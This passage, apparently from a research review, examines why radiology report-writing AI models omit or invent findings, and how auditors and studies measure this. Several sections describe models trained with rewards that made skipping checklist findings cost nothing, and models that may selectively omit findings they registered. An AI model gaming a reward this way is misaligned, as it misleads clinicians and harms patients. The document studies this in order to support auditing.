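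A closer analysis covered 178 instances of disease in 100 test cases. GRPO corrected 44 of the model's predictions and made 20 correct ones wrong. For over 70% of the corrected predictions, maps of the image areas that influenced the report looked much the same in the diseased region before and after GRPO. The rewards therefore seem to have mainly changed how the language model used features that the encoder already supplied. A badly chosen reward might suppress findings in the same way, but the study didn't test that.

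In their results, a MedGemma model trained in the same two stages correctly reported none of the 199 consolidations (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material) in the reference reports for the test images. Yet when the researchers marked a region and asked whether it showed consolidation, the model answered "yes" for 73.3% of the true cases in a random sample of 300, with a precision of 36.7%. These percentages fit 11 of 15 true cases and 19 false "yes" answers among the other 285. Correcting those counts for guessing gives a detection rate of about 71%.

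Zuo and colleagues describe the consolidations as missed, but the answers suggest that the model may have selectively omitted some of them. The evidence is limited because the number of true cases was probably small and each question named the disease and where to look. On a harder set that included questions the model had previously got wrong, recall was only 29.3%.

An auditor who suspects that a reward taught the system to omit findings should ask the developer for draft reports on the same images from the versions before and after reinforcement learning. If the earlier version reports a finding that the later one omits, and rarely reports that finding in patients who don't have it, reinforcement learning probably caused the omission.

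### An adjustable balance between precision and recall

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, let the user choose how cautious the model is. The clinical part of their reward is

$$R(\lambda) = \lambda \times \text{precision} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{recall}$$

Suppose an image shows four findings. A cautious draft states two of them and nothing false, while an inclusive draft states all four plus two false ones. When *λ* is 0.3, the cautious draft scores 0.65 and the inclusive one 0.90. When *λ* is 0.8, the cautious draft scores 0.90 and the inclusive one 0.73.

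During training, the software picks a random *λ* for each example and gives it to the part of the model that writes the text. A hospital can then change *λ* without retraining the model. On MIMIC-CXR, raising *λ* increased precision and reduced recall. F1 was highest at *λ* = 0.3, with a precision of 50.5% and a recall of 65.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest favouring recall for screening and precision for diagnostic tests.

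An auditor can also use a control like this to test for selective omission. Since *λ* affects only the writing stage, the encoder supplies the same image features at every setting. If lowering *λ* makes a pneumothorax appear in the draft, those features may already have contained evidence of it. Lower settings also add false findings, so the auditor has to check that a pneumothorax appears less often for similar patients without one.

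The scoring treats a finding that the reference doesn't mention as absent, so a high *λ* can also discourage the model from stating true findings that radiologists tend to leave out.

### A checklist on which silence cost nothing

*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a reward treats an unmentioned finding as if it had been marked absent. A model read a chest X-ray and marked each of 12 findings on a checklist as present or absent. The instructions asked it to cover all 12, but it could skip some. A second model, the checker, then judged whether the checklist supported a sentence from a radiologist's report, such as "No pleural effusion", without seeing the image.

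The checklist received a reward of 1 if the checker's verdict agreed with the label for that image, and 0 otherwise. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and no radiologist re-read the images. All the results therefore measure agreement with what radiologists wrote.

During training, software marked every unmentioned finding as "absent" before the checker saw the checklist. Skipping a finding therefore earned the same reward as marking it absent. The untrained model listed 10.4 findings on average. With no reward for completeness, three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced models averaging 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 findings. The model that averaged 7.6 listed only one finding in 30% of its checklists.

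The models skipped findings that were present almost as often as findings that were absent, so an omission was almost no evidence that a finding was absent. In the study's supplement, which combines counts for the untrained model and the three trained ones, the checklists skipped the finding in question in 155 of the 952 cases labeled as having it (16%) and 184 of the 952 labeled as not having it (19%).

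The researchers then gave the saved checklists to eight checkers, without adding entries for unmentioned findings. When a sentence correctly denied an unmentioned finding, Gemma-3-4B accepted the sentence 1.0% of the time, the checker used in training 64.0%, MedGemma 79.0% and Phi-4-mini 97.0%. Entering unmentioned findings as absent raised acceptance to at least 97.0% for every checker except Gemma-3-4B, but the other seven then also accepted 89.9% to 97.5% of the denials that contradicted the label.

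How unmentioned findings were handled also changed how much the training appeared to help. The researchers measured the benefit as the gain in sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, in percentage points. When they filled in the unmentioned findings and put the findings in a fixed order, the gain fell from 7.0 to 3.1 points as measured by MedGemma, but rose from 3.8 to 6.0 points as measured by the checker used in training. Telling the checkers that unlisted findings were absent did not remove this disagreement.

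In a follow-up, the researchers penalised omissions by subtracting a quarter of the share of findings left out from each checklist's score. A checklist that skipped six of the 12 findings lost 0.125. All three models trained with the penalty listed every finding on every validation checklist, but the researchers detected no improvement in how well the checklists separated images with a finding from images without it. One of these models marked the finding present on 46.3% of the images for which a report correctly denied it, compared with 28.2% for its counterpart trained without the penalty. The other two marked fewer findings present than their counterparts.

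The study shows why an audit needs a stated rule for how to treat findings that a report doesn't mention. Vosoughi and colleagues recommend using the same rule in training and evaluation, and reporting results under more than one rule if the choice affects the conclusions. The study doesn't show whether the models had registered the findings they skipped.

### Instructions, lists of findings and thresholds

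A product can also leave out findings because its maker gave it narrow instructions. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested the effect of such instructions with 64 written radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule and a dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax. When asked for all clinically significant findings, four models reported the dangerous one nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. When told to report only the nodule, all four models left out the dangerous finding in every case.

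The cases were written descriptions, so the models didn't have to detect anything in an image. Shin also pasted a star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when counting ribs, but it reported the star on nearly all the same images when asked to describe everything. A pasted star is not a disease, however, and Shin could not reliably measure the effect with real findings.

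As a remedy, Shin tested a second model that looked for omissions in the first model's reports. It recovered the dangerous finding in all 24 written cases and raised a false alert in three of 24 cases that had no dangerous finding. An auditor can test whether a product's instructions cause the omissions by replacing them with a request for every abnormality and comparing the drafts.

Some systems work from a fixed list of findings. CLarGen's classifier covers 18 abnormalities, and the language model that writes the report never receives the image. A finding outside the list can enter the draft only through the example reports, which describe other patients. A finding that never appears in any draft, however obvious on the image, is the sign of such a limit. An auditor should compare the product's list with the findings the hospital expects it to report.

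A system with a confidence threshold leaves out findings that score below it. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues' software looks for example reports that cover the abnormalities whose probability is at least 0.5. Suppose a product used the same cut-off to decide what to report, and gave the invented patient's pneumothorax a score of 0.4. The draft would omit it, even if similar patients without a pneumothorax scored below 0.1. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would restore it, along with any false findings that scored between 0.3 and 0.5. If the vendor provides the scores, an auditor can recognise this cause when omitted findings score just below the cut-off but well above the level for patients without them.

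### Omissions that help the reader

Leaving out a finding can make a report more useful. A physician treating a new pleural effusion may not need to read about a long-healed rib fracture or ordinary wear in the spine, and a long list of old changes could lead the physician to overlook a pneumothorax. The same fracture belongs in the report if the physician asked about an earlier injury. Whether an omission helps therefore depends on the patient and the physician's question, and a model that receives only the image lacks this information.

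A hospital can decide in advance which findings a draft may leave out, and for which kinds of examination. An auditor would still record those omissions under "no effect on care". The rule should cover only omissions, because writing "no fracture" when the image shows a healed one is wrong even if the fracture is unimportant.

None of these experiments provides evidence that report-writing models deliberately withhold findings, and Shin describes the omissions caused by narrow instructions as "non-strategic".

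### Finding the cause of the omitted pneumothorax

In the invented case, tests indicated that the model had registered the left pneumothorax before writing "No pneumothorax". Suppose the developer now provides the product's settings and an earlier version of the model, with these results, which are also invented:

| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Product settings | Pneumothorax is on the list, and there is no confidence threshold | The settings do not exclude it |
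| Ten drafts after a request for every abnormality | Pneumothorax in 1 | The usual instructions are not the main cause |
| Ten drafts from the version before reinforcement learning | Pneumothorax in 8 | The omission became common during later training |
| Ten drafts from that version for each of 40 similar patients without a pneumothorax | Pneumothorax in 4 of 400 | The earlier version was responding to the image |

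The developer should first examine the reward, including whether it penalises falsely reporting a pneumothorax more than omitting one. If the earlier version had also written "No pneumothorax" in most drafts, it would be better to start with the training reports. The developer could count how often that sentence appears in them and have radiologists check whether some of the images reported that way do show a pneumothorax.

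## What studies of unedited drafts have found

Many studies evaluate a model's draft reports before a radiologist has corrected them, and measure how often the drafts leave out findings or state false ones. These studies rarely test why the errors occur, so the cause of nearly all of them is unknown.

### Five models in an emergency department

The study by Lim and colleagues is the most detailed of these comparisons. Three thoracic radiologists each rated six reports for each of the 478 emergency patients, one from each of five models and one written by a radiologist during ordinary care. Each source therefore received 1,434 ratings. The raters could see the X-ray but did not know the source of each report. The models received a single frontal X-ray, with no clinical information or earlier images.

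The readers gave each report a RADPEER score, decided how much editing it needed and noted any hallucinations:

| Source | Unacceptable, significant miss (3b) | Any significant miss (2b or 3b) | Usable after minor edits at most | Usable as written | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 30.3% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 20.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 5.4% |
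| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 65.6% | 37.3% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 38.4% | 63.7% | 39.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 57.1% | 41.1% | 25.3% | 11.0% |

AIRead, from the Korean company Soombit.ai, did better than the radiologists on the first four measures, and the difference in hallucinations could have been due to chance. Lim and colleagues disclose that the two senior authors are Soombit.ai's chief technical officer and medical director, and that both own shares in the company. A radiologist with no ties to the company handled the data and the analysis.

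The radiologists' reports may not show what radiologists can do in better conditions. Residents had written about three-quarters of them, and specialists wrote the rest during the strike. But some radiologists may have seen the CT before they finalised the X-ray report, which would have made their reports look better.

The readers often disagreed about which reports were bad. Lim and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For unacceptable, significant misses, kappa was 0.389 across all the reports and only 0.069 for AIRead's. The published agreement figures imply that all three readers flagged the same draft in at most three cases, and that most of the 76 flags on AIRead's drafts were on drafts that only one reader flagged. The study is therefore better evidence of AIRead's average performance than of which drafts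 were unsafe.

### Hallucinations are not the same as false findings

This study used "hallucination" only for information that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier exam, the patient's history or a measurement. One MedVersa draft, for example, contained an invented statement about communication with a physician. A falsely reported opacity did not count, because an X-ray can show an opacity.

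The comparison with CT gives a better idea of how many findings were false. The next table shows the share of CT findings that each source reported. The last two rows add up the published counts for all 15 abnormalities on the study's list.

| Finding (cases on CT) | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (257) | 61% | 78% | 77% | 51% | 39% | 16% |
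| Pleural effusion (202) | 43% | 68% | 72% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Nodule or mass (112) | 21% | 37% | 27% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| Emphysema (84) | 6% | 15% | 5% | 6% | 20% | 2% |
| Enlarged heart (75) | 21% | 87% | 73% | 72% | 69% | 87% |
| Pneumothorax (9) | 78% | 78% | 22% | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| All 15 findings (889) | 35% | 56% | 50% | 33% | 32% | 18% |
| Stated findings that CT did not show | 19% | 35% | 49% | 35% | 34% | 67% |

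AIRead's reports stated 759 abnormalities, but CT showed only 494 of them. About a third of its stated findings were therefore false, almost the same share as for MAIRA-2 and MedVersa. Readers nevertheless marked hallucinations in 0.3% of ratings for AIRead and 17.4% for MAIRA-2. A hospital that chose AIRead for its low hallucination rate would get fewer invented comparisons but about the same share of false findings. MAIRA-2's high hallucination rate may partly reflect the test conditions, because Microsoft built it to use side views and earlier studies, which the researchers did not provide.

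The RADPEER scores seem to depend mainly on omissions, since they rank the five models in the same order as recall does. MedGemma scored better than MAIRA-2 and MedVersa even though about half of its stated findings were false, compared with about a third of theirs. Lim and colleagues observe that MedGemma's long lists of possibilities did well under RADPEER but made its reports harder to read. Five models are too few to establish a rule, and the readers judged the X-ray rather than the CT. Still, an auditor should not take a good RADPEER score as evidence that a model rarely states false findings.

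Recall is low for every source, partly because the reference standard is CT. No source reported any of the ten cases of miliary nodules, which are tiny nodules scattered through the lungs. But some reports omitted obvious disease. Lingshu left out all nine pneumothoraces, including a large one in a 26-year-old man that the other four models described. It also reported a breathing tube in a 66-year-old woman whose X-ray every reader had interpreted as normal.

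### A validation in four settings

AIRead's maker also supplied the model for a larger study, which Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues published in the journal *Radiology* in September 2025. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes the model, KARA-CXR, as trained on 8.8 million chest X-ray reports. Seven thoracic radiologists judged its drafts directly instead of comparing them with a reference report. According to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), the X-rays came from 1,539 people in an intensive care unit, an emergency department, health checkups and a public collection of outpatient images. The researchers compared the drafts with radiologists' reports in every setting except intensive care:

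| | KARA-CXR | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable after minor revision at most | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Acceptable without revision | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| Sensitivity for referable abnormalities | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| Specificity for referable abnormalities | 81.0% | 93.6% |

The two sets of reports appear equally good in the first row, but their errors were quite different. The radiologists' reports failed to identify 40.6% of the X-rays with a referable abnormality (one that calls for further attention), and the model's failed to identify 18.8%. Among X-rays without one, the radiologists' reports wrongly indicated an abnormality in 6.4% and the model's in 19.0%.

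The effect of this difference depends on who is examined. If 100 of 1,000 people at a health checkup had a referable abnormality, the model's reports would, at these rates, miss 19 of them and raise a false alarm for 171 healthy people. The radiologists' reports would miss 41 and raise 58 false alarms.

These rates are per X-ray, not per finding, so a draft that reports an effusion but omits a pneumothorax on the same image could still count as having identified an abnormal X-ray. Most of the radiologists surveyed for the study said the drafts were not yet reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports.

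*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises another large chest X-ray study, in which the gap between the model and radiologists was smaller. Readers noted omitted findings in 18.5% of ratings of the model's reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports. They noted false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively. The model and the radiologists each received 8,580 ratings, but these covered fewer patients because several readers rated the same reports.

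### General-purpose models

The models above were made for medicine. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested two general-purpose commercial models from 2025, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, along with four open models. They used 856 frontal X-rays of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR and made three requests about each:

- Describe all the findings.
- Say whether one named finding is present.
- Give a differential diagnosis, which is a list of diseases that could explain the image.

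This produced 15,408 outputs. The reference standard was a set of 12 labels that software had extracted from the radiologists' reports.

Wang and Li counted 44,888 errors. False findings, which they call fabrications, made up 50.3% and omissions 30.2%. The rest included wrong locations, wrong severity and faulty reasoning. These percentages are shares of all errors, not rates at which a model makes each kind. They also combine errors from all three requests, and only the first request resembles writing a report. Of the 22,560 false findings, 8,375 came from the request for a differential diagnosis, but a model that lists pneumonia as a possibility has not necessarily stated that the patient has it.

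When asked to describe all findings, GPT-5.1 made at least one omission or false statement in 86.9% of outputs and Gemini 3 Flash in 95.7%. The study does not report omissions and false statements separately for this request. Across all three requests, GPT-5.1 had 3.1 false findings for every omission and Gemini 3 Flash had 5.8. The two ratios are not strictly comparable because keyword-matching software counted GPT-5.1's errors, while a Gemini model counted those of the other five systems, including Gemini 3 Flash.

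The two kinds of error are easier to tell apart on normal X-rays. If the labels contain no abnormality, a model has nothing to omit, and any finding it states counts as false. Keyword matching detected at least one false finding in 54.0% of GPT-5.1's outputs on these X-rays and in 89.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The request for possible diagnoses probably raised both figures.

Some of the findings counted as false may also be real, since radiologists leave findings out of their reports. Two members of the research team checked 250 outputs by hand, which tested how well the software detected errors against the labels but could not establish whether the labels described the images correctly.

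The models most often invented common findings: lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and enlarged heart (24.1%). They most often omitted uncommon ones, including fractures (75.0%) and pneumothorax (71.2%). Both results could arise if the models write "opacity" readily but "fracture" seldom, because mentioning a finding more often leads to more inventions and fewer omissions. The omission rates for rare findings are uncertain, because only 18 of the X-rays had a fracture and 21 a pneumothorax.

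### Two smaller evaluations by radiologists

Two other studies from 2026 had radiologists judge the drafts of a new model, but neither fully separates omissions from false findings.

*TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that drafts reports from chest X-rays and the patient's clinical history. A radiologist graded 100 of its drafts by the risk that their errors posed to the patient. Errors posed an immediate risk in 48 drafts, a long-term risk in 35 and no risk in 34; 17 drafts were counted in both of the first two groups. When the radiologist ignored errors about tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the number with no risk rose to 50. The model often reported one device and left out others on the same image. It also missed nodules, gave wrong locations and reported a small number of false findings, but the risk grades do not show how many drafts had each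 type of error.

A second radiologist graded the same drafts and agreed with the first on 55% of them. They would have agreed on about 35% by chance, so kappa was only 0.303. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.446. The count of 34 drafts without risk therefore depends a good deal on who graded them.

Mondal and colleagues also had language models condense the drafts into lists of abnormalities, and a radiologist found no errors in 88 of the 100 lists that GPT-4 Turbo produced. This appears to measure how faithfully GPT-4 Turbo condensed the drafts, not whether the drafts matched the X-rays, so a list could count as error-free even if the draft had omitted a pneumothorax.

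Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CPVB-RG*, tested a model that uses the current X-ray, an earlier one if available, and clinical text. Three radiologists evaluated drafts for 135 patients, chosen to cover 14 categories of finding:

| Judgment | Drafts |
|---|---|
| Completely correct | 60.7% |
| Correct, with minor omissions | 28.9% |
| Some correct content, with false statements, important omissions or both | 5.9% |
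| Completely incorrect | 4.4% |

Xiang and colleagues combine the first two rows and call 89.6% of the drafts "overall correct". That total includes drafts with omissions but excludes any with a false statement. One radiologist assessed the drafts first, and the other two reviewed that assessment. This can catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often three radiologists working independently would agree.

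The same model looks much weaker when software compares its drafts with radiologists' reports. On MIMIC-CXR, its precision was 55.2% and its recall 48.2%, so it left out about half of the abnormalities in the reference reports. The patients were different, and the software counted a hedged mention as a positive finding. A radiologist can also consider a draft correct overall even if it omits several findings.

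### Reports on CT scans

Wang, Chang and colleagues compared five models on chest CT and reported both rates, shown in the table below. The labels came from radiologists' reports, so these figures have the same weakness as those of Wang and Li.

Experts have also rated model-written brain CT reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* groups this work with studies that measured acceptance, quality or whether experts could tell a model's report from a person's. None of these measures separates omissions from false findings. Experts' inability to tell the reports apart is especially weak evidence of accuracy, because a draft that wrongly calls a brain scan normal can read like a radiologist's report on a healthy patient.

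### The results side by side

| Study | Drafts | Judged against | Unreported findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Five models, 478 emergency X-rays | Same-day CT, 15 findings | 44–82% of findings on CT (radiologists 65%) | 34–67% of stated findings (radiologists 19%) |
| Hwang and colleagues, as reported by AuntMinnie | KARA-CXR, X-rays of 1,539 people | Judgment of seven radiologists for acceptability | 18.8% of X-rays with a referable abnormality (radiologists 40.6%) | 19.0% of X-rays without one (radiologists 6.4%) |
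| Study in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* | One model, 8,580 ratings | Readers' judgment | 18.5% of ratings (radiologists 17.8%) | 11.3% of ratings (radiologists 9.7%) |
| Wang and Li | Six models, 856 X-rays, three requests | Labels from reports | 30.2% of all errors | 50.3% of all errors |
| Mondal and colleagues | One model, 100 X-ray studies | Judgment of two radiologists | Not separated: 66% of drafts posed a risk | Not separated |
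| Xiang and colleagues, clinical cases | One model, 135 patients | Judgment of three radiologists | Not fully separated: 28.9% of drafts had only minor omissions | Not separated |
| Xiang and colleagues, MIMIC-CXR | The same model | Labels from reports | 51.8% of labelled findings | 44.8% of stated findings |
| Wang, Chang and colleagues | Five models, chest CT | Labels from reports | 69–95% of labelled findings | 48–71% of stated findings |

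### Why the rates cannot be compared

Some percentages in the table are shares of findings, while others are shares of X-rays, ratings or errors. The studies also differ in four other ways that using the same denominator would not remove.

The miss rate can depend on the mix of patients. In the study by Lim and colleagues, readers recorded an unacceptable, significant miss in 30.7% of ratings of MAIRA-2's drafts for patients aged 65 or over and 17.0% for younger patients, with the same model, readers and scoring. A hospital with older patients could therefore see nearly twice the rate of these misses as one with younger patients.

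Radiologists' trust in drafts also varies with the setting. The Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology based its position statement, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), on a survey of experts. According to jryoungw's summary, *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, 20 thoracic radiologists tried KARA-CXR and AIRead in six clinical settings, using X-rays from their own hospitals. They reached a positive consensus only for health screening, where most people are healthy, and only on the tools' reliability and their use in hospitals where a radiologist validates each report.

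The reference standard matters as much. Comparing drafts with CT tends to raise the count of unreported findings, and comparing them with incomplete past reports tends to raise the count of false ones. When readers judge a draft without a fixed list of findings, the count depends on what they notice and consider worth marking.

Studies also define errors differently, most obviously "hallucination". Lim and colleagues found hallucinations in 0.3% to 17.4% of ratings for the five models, and Wang and Li found them in 61.9% to 82.3% of outputs for their six. Wang and Li count omissions and false findings as hallucinations, whereas Lim and colleagues count neither, except for false statements that a single X-ray could not support.

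A model's results also depend on its inputs. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, adding clinical text to the current and earlier X-rays raised F1 from 0.347 to 0.471. Mondal and colleagues ran MAIRA-2 without earlier studies and got a CheXbert F1 of 0.368, compared with the 0.581 its developers published. The two tests also used different sets of X-rays, so the missing earlier studies may not explain the whole drop.

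Part of the difference between the two models may also come from the wording of the instructions. Lim and colleagues told MedGemma only to "Describe this X-ray", and it wrote very long reports. They asked Lingshu for findings and an impression in a set format, and its reports had a median length of 32 words. They also used the smallest MedGemma model, with 4 billion parameters, because the larger version that reads images was not available when they began.

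### Patterns that hold across the studies

Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems because all the reports cover the same patients and are checked against the same reference. In all three studies that include radiologists' own reports and count false findings, the models reported more false findings than the radiologists did. This was true of each of the five models Lim and colleagues tested, of KARA-CXR and, by a small margin, of the model in the systematic review.

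Omissions show no such pattern. AIRead, MedGemma and KARA-CXR left out fewer findings than the radiologists did, MAIRA-2 and MedVersa left out slightly more, and Lingshu left out far more. The emergency department radiologists wrote such brief reports that a model could state more findings than they did and still omit many.

The tendency to overstate common findings and omit rare ones also appears with more than one reference standard. Wang and Li found it using labels from reports. In the CT comparison, the five models reported most of the enlarged hearts, but about 50% to 70% of their statements that a heart was enlarged were false. None reported more than 37% of the nodules and masses. There are exceptions to the pattern. AIRead, for example, reported seven of the nine pneumothoraces.

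Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. Wang and Li combined their six models by accepting a finding only if a minimum number of them mentioned it. Raising that minimum from one model to three cut the rate of false findings from 32.9% to 5.4%, but increased the omission rate from 12.4% to 53.0%. A developer who advertises a large fall in hallucinations should therefore also report the change in omissions.

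Longer text tends to contain more errors, but length is a poor guide to which draft reports contain errors. Across all of Wang and Li's outputs, length predicted whether an output contained an error with an AUROC of 0.782. Much of that predictive power came from the difference between short answers to yes-or-no questions and long answers to the other requests. Among descriptions of findings alone, the AUROC was only 0.645.

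Ratings of drafts can also depend on who gives them. In an earlier study, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, emergency physicians rated unedited drafts about as highly as radiologists' reports and higher than reports from a teleradiology service, whose radiologists work remotely. The physicians rated accuracy and text quality but did not count omissions and false findings separately.

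The evidence is thinnest for rare, urgent findings. With only nine pneumothoraces, the 95% confidence interval for AIRead's recall runs from 40% to 97%. An auditor would need roughly 70 cases to measure a recall of about 75% to within 10 percentage points. Collecting them would take about 3,800 emergency patients at the rate Lim and colleagues observed, so a hospital may need to search its records for X-rays with a confirmed pneumothorax instead of relying on a random sample.

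## What radiologists catch when they review a draft

Errors in an unedited draft reach the patient's physician only if the radiologist doesn't correct them during review. In the invented draft, the reported opacity gives the radiologist a reason to look at the right lower lobe, but nothing gives a reason to look for the healed rib fracture. This suggests the hypothesis that radiologists catch false findings more often than unreported ones, which they can discover only by reading the image again.

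False denials should fall between the two. "No pneumothorax" gives the radiologist something to check, but it looks just like the many true denials in most reports.

There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Radiologists are supposed to read the whole image anyway, and a careful reader may notice the fracture even if the draft doesn't mention it. A false finding can also be hard to reject once it is in the draft, especially if the image contains a faint shadow in the right place. Rao and colleagues describe references to non-existent earlier studies as easier to detect, but they group false findings with omissions as errors that often go unnoticed.

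### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a radiologist to accept an invented opacity or, as the hypothesis predicts, to overlook a fracture because the software didn't flag it.

Before AI drafts, radiologists had a similar problem called satisfaction of report, in which they rely too much on an earlier report. A draft might have a stronger effect, because it describes the current image and the radiologist can sign it with few changes. But radiologists may trust software less than they trust a colleague. Satisfaction of search could add to the problem if a radiologist confirms an effusion in the draft and stops looking before finding a pneumothorax that the draft doesn't mention.

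In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, the thoracic radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong lists automation bias among the risks of AI-written reports. Hong also says that reviewing and revising a draft can be at least as burdensome as writing a report from scratch, which gives a busy radiologist a reason to accept the draft unchanged. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment on automation bias in mammography, in which software suggested a standard assessment category to the reader. Readers in such experiments always have a suggestion to agree or disagree with, so the results can't show whether radiologists catch findings that a draft leaves out.

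### Experiments with planted errors

A direct test of the hypothesis would be to plant both kinds of error in drafts and count how many of each remain after review. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) came close to this. One radiologist and two residents reported 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard normal template or a simulated draft. GPT-4 made the drafts by adding findings from the original reports to the template. It put one to three errors, such as false findings and omissions, into half of them.

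The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 with the template. That is about 8 errors in 30 reports compared with 11 in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds. The researchers didn't report how many planted errors of each kind the readers caught. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded.

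The reporting software would have complicated such a comparison anyway. It highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether true or false, so a planted false finding stood out. If GPT-4 left out an effusion, the template's sentence "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" would usually remain without highlighting, so the draft would falsely deny the effusion in what looked like routine text.

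In the study by Corbière and colleagues, radiologists compared altered CT reports with the originals. They logged 1.3 errors per reading when the plan was to insert one or two, 2.7 when it was three or four, and 4.2 when it was five to seven. They may therefore have overlooked a larger share of the errors in the reports with the most errors, even with the correct report to compare. But these totals don't show which of the inserted errors they found, and comparing two texts is easier than searching an image.

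Better evidence on the two kinds of error comes from other medical documents. In an experiment by Biro and co-authors, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained either an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers checked whether each physician's edits had removed the error before the reply was "sent". epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty replies went out unedited.

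Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that physicians caught omissions about as often as inaccuracies, whereas language models were much worse at catching omissions. The researchers gave eight checker designs the transcript of a consultation and a note about it, and measured how often each checker scored a flawed note below the correct version. Guessing would give 0.5. The checkers reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the note contained added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it omitted something. The researchers conclude that this asymmetry seems to be characteristic of machine checkers, not of review in general.

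That conclusion may not extend to radiology. Four planted errors are too few to show that physicians catch both kinds equally well. A physician can also reread a patient's message in seconds, whereas a chest CT contains hundreds of slices, and a small nodule may appear in only a few of them.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* gives a smaller example from hospital notes. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the invention, and the least experienced left it in. Of the 36 comparison notes that the same physicians had written by hand, 21 also lacked the omitted item. Many of the omitted details may therefore have been unimportant, but the comparison doesn't show how often physicians restored them when editing a draft.

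For radiologists, the hypothesis is plausible but untested. A better experiment would use X-rays that show a pneumothorax and give different radiologists different drafts of the same image. One draft would report the pneumothorax, one would state that there is none, and one would not mention it. The experiment would also include X-rays without a pneumothorax whose drafts report one. Some radiologists would need to read every image without a draft, because radiologists can miss a faint pneumothorax even without automation bias.

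### Northwestern's study of drafts in daily use

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, by Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, reports the largest published study of drafts in routine care. The study took place at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital health system, between November 2023 and April 2024. Radiologists could open a draft in their usual software and edit it. The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays reported this way with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using drafts.

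Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use drafts showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up probably doesn't explain the drop. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* emphasises gains of "up to 40%", which only some radiologists achieved. Several of the researchers have patents or pending applications, and the university is commercialising the tool.

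The radiologists changed, added or deleted words amounting to 31% of the draft's length for the median chest X-ray and 63% for the median X-ray of other parts of the body. These percentages include changes of style, so they don't measure how many clinical errors the radiologists corrected.

Other radiologists rated the accuracy of the final reports on 800 of the X-rays, half of them reported with drafts, without knowing which reports had started as drafts. They scored each report from 1 (disagreement with most of the report) to 4 (all findings appropriately stated), and recorded omissions, extraneous content and errors of context. Reports written with and without drafts did not differ detectably in their scores or in any of these problems.

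This is the best evidence so far that drafts don't cause many extra omissions in practice, but the sample was small for detecting rare errors. As a rough guide, if 5% of reports written without drafts left out an important finding, comparing 400 of them with 400 written from drafts would usually detect a rise to 10% but would miss a rise to 7% about three times in four.

The researchers also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists add to finished reports. They found 16 before the drafts were introduced and 17 with them. A radiologist writes an addendum only after someone notices an error, so this count excludes any omission in a draft that neither the radiologist nor the patient's physician noticed.

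### The pneumothorax alerts

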